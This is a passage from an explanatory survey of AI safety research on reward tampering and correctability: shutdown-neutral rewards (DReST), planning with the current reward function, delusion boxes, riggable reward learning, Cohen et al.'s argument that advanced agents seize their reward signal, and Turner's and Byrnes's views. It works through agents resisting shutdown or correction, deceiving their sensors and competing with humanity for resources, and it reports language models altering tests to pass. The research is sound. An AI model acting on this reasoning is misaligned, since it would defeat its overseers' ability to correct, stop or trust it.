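These tests support the mechanism for hacks that take more than one step. Two of them involve only two steps, and none uses a planner with a learned world model. Under MONA, such a planner would lose most of what makes it useful. In TD-MPC's scoring formula, MONA would mean a horizon of one step, with the overseer's approval replacing the value function. The agent could still predict the immediate result of an action, but the overseer would have to do the long-range planning.

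Performance therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. If the robot could save two steps by going through the garden, but its owner doesn't know the gate is open, the owner won't approve the first step towards it. With ordinary training, the robot could find the shortcut by trial and error. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly for this kind of reason, and adds that an agent trained on short-term goals might still acquire long-term ones by accident. Another reader expects the most valuable tasks to take a year or more and to be hard to divide into steps that anyone can judge separately.

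MONA's supporters can reply that much current training already resembles it. Byrnes agrees that language models trained on human feedback have a similar setup, and that this probably limits their tendency to seek long-term power. He fears that developers will abandon this setup as they trade safety for capability.

### Indifference to when shutdown comes

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower problem: an agent that gets more reward by running longer has a reason to prevent its owner from switching it off. The paper's reward function, DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories), trains an agent to do its task well however long it runs, but to have no preference between shorter and longer runs.

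The agent plays a series of short episodes. In each it can collect coins, and it can affect how long the episode lasts, for instance by pressing a button that delays shutdown. The reward for episode $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,n - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $c$ is the value of the coins the agent collected, and $m$ is the most it could have collected in an episode of that length. The number of possible lengths is $k$, and $n$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series. Since $\lambda$ is less than 1, repeating a choice lowers the reward.

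Suppose the agent chooses between two lengths, with $\lambda = 0.9$, and has chosen the long one four times in a row. On the fifth episode, choosing long again multiplies its reward by $0.9^{2} = 0.81$, while choosing short multiplies it by $0.9^{-2} \approx 1.23$. The agent doesn't remember the earlier episodes, so it can't alternate, and it does best by choosing each length half the time. The fraction $c/m$ rewards it for working equally hard at both lengths.

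Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small gridworlds and measured their usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness was the share of available coins that an agent collected, given the episode's length. Neutrality was the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for an agent that always picks the same length. Agents trained on an ordinary reward were useful but strongly preferred the length that offered more coins. The DReST agents scored high on both measures.

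A highly useful agent can still collect less in total than an ordinary one, because the usefulness measure adjusts for the length of the run. If the delivery robot can make 2 deliveries in a short run and 4 in a long one, an ordinary agent delays shutdown every time and makes 4. A perfectly useful and neutral agent averages 3, or 25% fewer. An owner who decides when the robot stops may not mind, since the robot still does everything it can in the time it has.

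The safety argument assumes that an agent with no preference between run lengths will not use effort or resources to make one length more likely. Pressing a button half the time in a grid, where pressing it takes no effort, is weak evidence about what a capable planner would do if resisting shutdown required a long plan and many resources. DReST also leaves the rest of the agent's behaviour to the task reward, so a robot that is neutral about being switched off may still break the vase and hide the pieces, whether the run is short or long. The reward is behaviorist in Byrnes's sense because it depends only on the coins and the length of the run, so it can't distinguish an agent that is truly neutral from one that acts neutral only during training.

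## Keeping the agent from tampering with its reward

A robot that hides a broken vase takes advantage of what its owner doesn't know, but it leaves the reward function as it was. It might also be able to change the function. Suppose there is a maintenance switch near the long route. A detour to press it adds two steps to the trip, and every delivery from then on registers as 100 instead of 10. The long route returns 10 − 6 = 4 without the detour and 100 − 8 = 92 with it.

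Whether the robot presses the switch depends on which rewards its planner adds up. If the planner predicts the rewards that the robot will receive, the detour to the switch scores 88 higher than skipping it. If the planner scores the detour with the robot's current reward function, a delivery is still worth 10, so the detour returns 10 − 8 = 2 and the robot leaves the switch alone. Both planners can use the same world model and correctly predict the effect of the switch.

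The source of the reward therefore affects whether the planner chooses the detour. If the planner uses a formula stored in its software, it scores the detour at 2. A reward model trained on recorded rewards could lead to either result. If the recordings contain no switch presses, the model has been trained only on deliveries worth 10. After a single press, the recordings include a delivery worth 100, and training on it pushes the planner towards the detour.

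### Planning with today's function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2019, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) work out which kinds of agent have a reason to tamper. They distinguish changing the reward function, as the switch does, from changing the information the function receives. A self-driving car would do the latter if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. The robot that breaks a vase because the formula has no term for vases does neither, since it leaves the reward process alone.

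Write $\Theta_t$ for the settings of the reward function at step $t$, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ for the reward it gives to state $S_t$. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

so it gains if it can raise the later settings. The proposed remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, replaces this with

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The agent now scores every future state with the settings it has when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

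One way to look for incentives is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. If the diagram is right, an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the rewards it maximises. Even when there is such a path, the agent may not have the incentive.

An ordinary agent's future reward function directly affects its reward. Scoring with the current function removes this direct effect, but an indirect one can remain, because the future function also determines what the agent will do later.

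### Accepting a correction

Suppose the robot's current reward function has no vase penalty, so the robot takes the short route for a return of 6. Its owner plans to add a penalty of 5 this evening. The robot would then take the long route, which has a return of 4 under the current function. A robot that foresees this expects to lose 2 on every later trip, so it has reason to spend one step avoiding its owner, since the next delivery alone would make up for that step.

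Everitt and colleagues call this kind of agent TI-considering. TI stands for time inconsistency, which means that an agent's preferred plan changes when its reward function changes. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would use today's reward function to choose all its later actions. The evening's correction does not affect its calculations, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the correction. Orseau and Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to make agents safe to interrupt.

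A small gridworld shows the difference. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake when the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. The table gives the best behaviour for each design, worked out by reasoning rather than by training agents.

| What the agent maximises | What it does | What this implies for correction |
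|---|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds | Evades or reverses any correction that lowers its reward |
| Today's function, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Today's function, ignoring changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds | Allows correction |

Ignoring changes to the reward function also leaves a robot exposed to accidental ones. If the maintenance switch lay directly on the long route, a TI-ignoring robot would have no reason to step around it. After pressing it by accident, the robot would accept trips of up to 100 steps, because each delivery would now register as 100. A TI-considering robot would protect its reward function from such accidents, but it would also try to prevent its owner from changing it.

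An ordinary planner can be TI-ignoring if it searches through sequences of its own actions and scores them all with one fixed reward function, because the search doesn't account for a later reward function choosing later actions. Among model-free methods, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA may take them into account. Q-learning learns from the action the agent currently rates best, while SARSA learns from the action the agent will actually take next.

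These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If neighbours could read the robot's function and would open their gates only to a robot that valued their flower beds, the robot would have a reason to change its function just to get through the gates. The function must also score only the state of the world, not which reward function is in force. The result for TI-considering agents also requires that changes to the function reveal nothing about how the world works.

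### The delusion box

Planning with the current reward function does not stop the robot from taping a picture of a delivered parcel over its camera. If the current function gives +10 for that image, one step of taping returns 10 − 1 = 9.

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an idealised form of this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They placed a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box with any function $d$, so that when the world sends the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. Ring and Orseau asked which of four very capable learning agents would use the box.

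An agent that maximises reward can program the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it believes with probability $p$ that the box exists, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without it. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, the agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to display observations that meet the goal, and one that is rewarded for correct predictions uses it to display something easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because the box can show only what the agent has programmed, and constant use would keep the agent from learning anything new.

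Ring and Orseau give arguments for these claims, not full proofs. They also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. Under some conditions, the reward-maximising agent then behaves like one whose only aim is to survive, because it collects full reward as long as its code stays intact.

### Rewards computed on the world model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a remedy in which the agent first infers a model of the world from its observations and actions, and then computes its utility, which plays the role of reward here, from the state of that model. A delivery robot built this way would check whether its model places the parcel with the customer, rather than whether its camera shows a delivered parcel. If the robot taped a picture of a delivered parcel over its camera, the model would include that action, so the picture would not be evidence of a delivery.

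In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them and receives a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the third. It can overwrite its observations, which gives it a simple delusion box. The hidden variable copies the previous value of one of the visible variables, so the agent always guesses correctly if it does not overwrite its observations. But one of the visible variables takes an unexpected value 1% of the time, so after the agent overwrites its observations, the accuracy of its guesses soon drops to 99% and then falls towards 50%. Overwriting therefore lowers its expected utility, and Hibbard proves that the agent will not do it.

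The proof covers only this example. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it no longer has this reason to avoid the box. The designer must also describe the parcel before the agent has learned its model. If nothing in the learned model matches that description, the agent has no usable goal.

Wireheading is another name for this kind of tampering, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly concludes that an agent has no direct incentive to deceive its own sensors if its utility depends only on the real state behind its observations. When its utility is the reward signal instead, the highest-scoring states include those in which it has fixed the signal at its maximum.

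Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's idea into a general design in which the reward function receives the agent's belief state, its summary of what it knows about the world. This raises a new problem when the world model changes. Suppose one model uses the pair (0.9, 0.1) to represent 90% confidence that the parcel has arrived, and a retrained model uses (0.1, 0.9) for the same belief. An unchanged reward function would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may resist learning in order to keep its old world model. An agent that plans as if the model will stay the same has no such incentive.

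The reward function also has to interpret belief states correctly, or a planner will look for states that the function misinterprets. And the observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, since a belief state can't contain information the agent never received.

TD-MPC and Dreamer predict reward from a latent state rather than a camera image, much as in Hibbard's design, but this alone does not protect against tampering. Their reward networks learn from recorded rewards. If the robot once received +10 for a taped-on picture, the network learns to predict +10 for the latent state that includes the tape.

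A reward function could instead take the agent's entire history of observations and actions as input and give reward only if the agent had followed an approved course of action. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who already knew that policy could program it into the agent directly. They consider it more practical to combine belief-based rewards with planning that ignores changes to the reward function, which under their assumptions removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering. They present no trained agents, and say that finding a good reward function remains an open problem.

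### Steering what the agent learns

A robot that learns from its owner's judgements while it works can also tamper with its reward by influencing which judgements it receives, without touching its code or camera. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have.

They describe the process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it is expected to produce,

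$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R} P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so whatever has happened already. If the agent can shift this average by acting differently, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if it learns about a fact that the environment has already settled. Each possible environment $\mu$ then has its own probabilities for the reward functions, and the history serves only as evidence about which environment is real:

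$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu} P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. A future banker will collect a reward of 10, and a future doctor will collect 1. Asking the same question can be honest learning or manipulation, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
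|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | None, since both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The odds stay even, but if the parents disagree, the choice decides the career | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The child can ask the mother and collect 10 | Riggable |

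An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opposite reward function. The chance of each function stays at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still makes the change because losing at chess is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process is equivalent, in expectation, to an uninfluenceable one.

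Rigging can also make an agent do worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose the robot's owner will set a vase penalty of 5 unless the robot first spends one step asking a housemate, who will set no penalty. The robot's best return is 4 if the owner decides, but 6 − 1 = 5 if it visits the housemate and then takes the short route, so it makes the visit. Going straight to the short route would have scored 1 more with or without the penalty, so the visit helps the robot only by selecting the easier reward function.

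Everitt and colleagues examine two ways to make the learning uninfluenceable. In direct learning, the robot treats the owner's real preferences as a hidden fact and each judgement as evidence about them. If it knows that the housemate's answer is not evidence of the owner's preferences, it gains nothing by asking. Its only remaining incentive is to make the evidence more informative, which is usually helpful but could also lead a capable agent to interrogate people by force. The designer also has to specify how preferences lead to judgements, including judgements the robot has influenced. If that specification is wrong, the robot may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

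In the other method, the agent estimates which reward function people would have supplied if it had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as going to the owner and waiting there. The robot then acts on that function whatever the housemate says. This requires a model of how people would have responded in a situation that never occurred, and the robot may ignore a real correction if the owner would not have made it in that situation. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent plan without considering possible changes to its learning process, so that people can replace the process if it fails.

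### When the signal and its meaning coincide

Each of these remedies gives the agent something better than a reward signal alone. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent with only the signal will eventually seize control of it.

A thought experiment that Cohen describes in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* removes the difficulty of judging outcomes. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the display and sends the number to an agent, which learns how its actions change that number.

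The agent's reward may depend on the state of the world or on the number in front of the camera, and everything the agent has observed fits both explanations. It could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it up to the camera. It would then receive a reward of 1, because its reward is whatever number the camera reads. Any such test would support the camera explanation, so no observation can rule it out.

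The agent then has a reason to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who interfere, and would therefore compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. According to a University of Oxford summary, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would win, leaving people without the energy to grow food.

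The argument assumes that the agent thinks of the camera explanation, has no strong initial bias towards the intended one, and plans rationally about what is worth learning. It also assumes that the agent loses little by testing which explanation is right, and that there is some way to take control of the signal. For the outcome to be catastrophic, the agent must also be able to defeat people who try to stop it.

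The assumption about bias may be easier to satisfy than it sounds, because an agent that plans far ahead has reason to test even an unlikely idea if the test sacrifices little reward. Suppose the delivery robot assigns a 1% probability to a taped-on picture counting as a delivery, and testing this takes one step, which lowers its return by 1. If the picture does count, each later trip returns 9 instead of 4. The expected gain is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 per trip, so the test is worthwhile if the robot has more than 20 trips ahead.

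A designer can give the agent a reward function over states of its world model, so that it doesn't have to infer its goal from a signal it observes, such as a number seen through a camera. But someone then has to write that function or learn it from data that the agent cannot influence.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several other ways to prevent tampering, including imitating people, risk aversion, inverse reinforcement learning, short-sighted agents and quantilization, and they raise concerns about each. A quantilizing agent picks at random from the better actions in a trusted set instead of always picking the best. MONA is a version of the short-sighted approach.

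### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with rewards does not usually make it pursue reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which probably concern rubbish and bins. The agent later learns what the button does. Training has not strengthened any plan to press it, and the agent can predict that pressing it would train it to press the button and neglect the rubbish. If its learned aim is a clean room, it has a reason not to press the button.

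Turner anticipates the objection that training selects agents for high reward. He replies that evolution selected animals for reproductive success without making it their main goal. And if reward always accompanies a clean room during training, selection favours pursuing a clean room as strongly as pursuing reward. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy don't settle the matter either, because they require an agent to try actions no sensible agent would try in the real world.

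The comparison with evolution shows that selection for reward need not produce a reward optimizer, but not that such agents are unlikely. Selection also stops being neutral between agents that pursue reward and agents that pursue the task once the two differ during training, as when a robot hides a broken vase and keeps its reward. Turner accepts that an early accident with the button could teach an agent to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences.

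In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods. He had considered a few model-based designs and expected the main lessons to carry over, but said the design would strongly affect what an agent comes to value.

Byrnes had already examined the model-based case in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). The agents he describes are designed to plan, so they certainly pursue something, namely whatever their learned reward model and value function score highly. That may be parcels, vases or the reward signal itself. The agents cannot query the true reward function about an imagined state, so they can learn about it only from the rewards they receive.

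Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, which competes with an agent's other aims, from a strong one, which replaces them. He thinks learning tends to prevent the strong drive because it responds to errors in predicting reward. For example, a robot might be rewarded for delivering parcels. Once its idea of a delivered parcel predicts the reward accurately, no prediction error remains. If the robot later discovers that a signal in its computer predicts the reward equally well, nothing transfers the parcel's value to the signal.

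Byrnes disagrees with Cohen and colleagues about how the agent learns. Their agent keeps every explanation that fits the data and runs a test when one of them predicts more reward, while Byrnes's agent settles on the first explanation that works. Current systems are closer to Byrnes's description, but a planner with an exploration bonus, such as the one Kazemipour and colleagues built, deliberately tries what it has rarely tried. If a robot with such a planner presses the maintenance switch once, it receives a reward of 100 instead of the 10 it predicted. This prediction error restarts the learning, and the robot may come to value the switch without valuing reward in general.

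Byrnes also thinks that an agent with learned aims will, by default, try to disable the process that revises them. A TI-considering agent avoids its user for the same reason. So even if Turner is right about reward, an agent may want to control the button to stop anyone from changing its aims.

Most of the evidence from trained systems in 2025 and 2026 comes from language models, which don't plan with a separate world model and reward function. On programming tasks, some models have altered the tests or exploited the grading program instead of writing working code, much as the model in the MONA experiments wrote easy tests for itself. This behaviour shows that a system can interfere with its own scoring without being the ideal agent in Cohen's argument. It doesn't show what the model is pursuing, because passing tests and receiving high reward almost always coincided during training.
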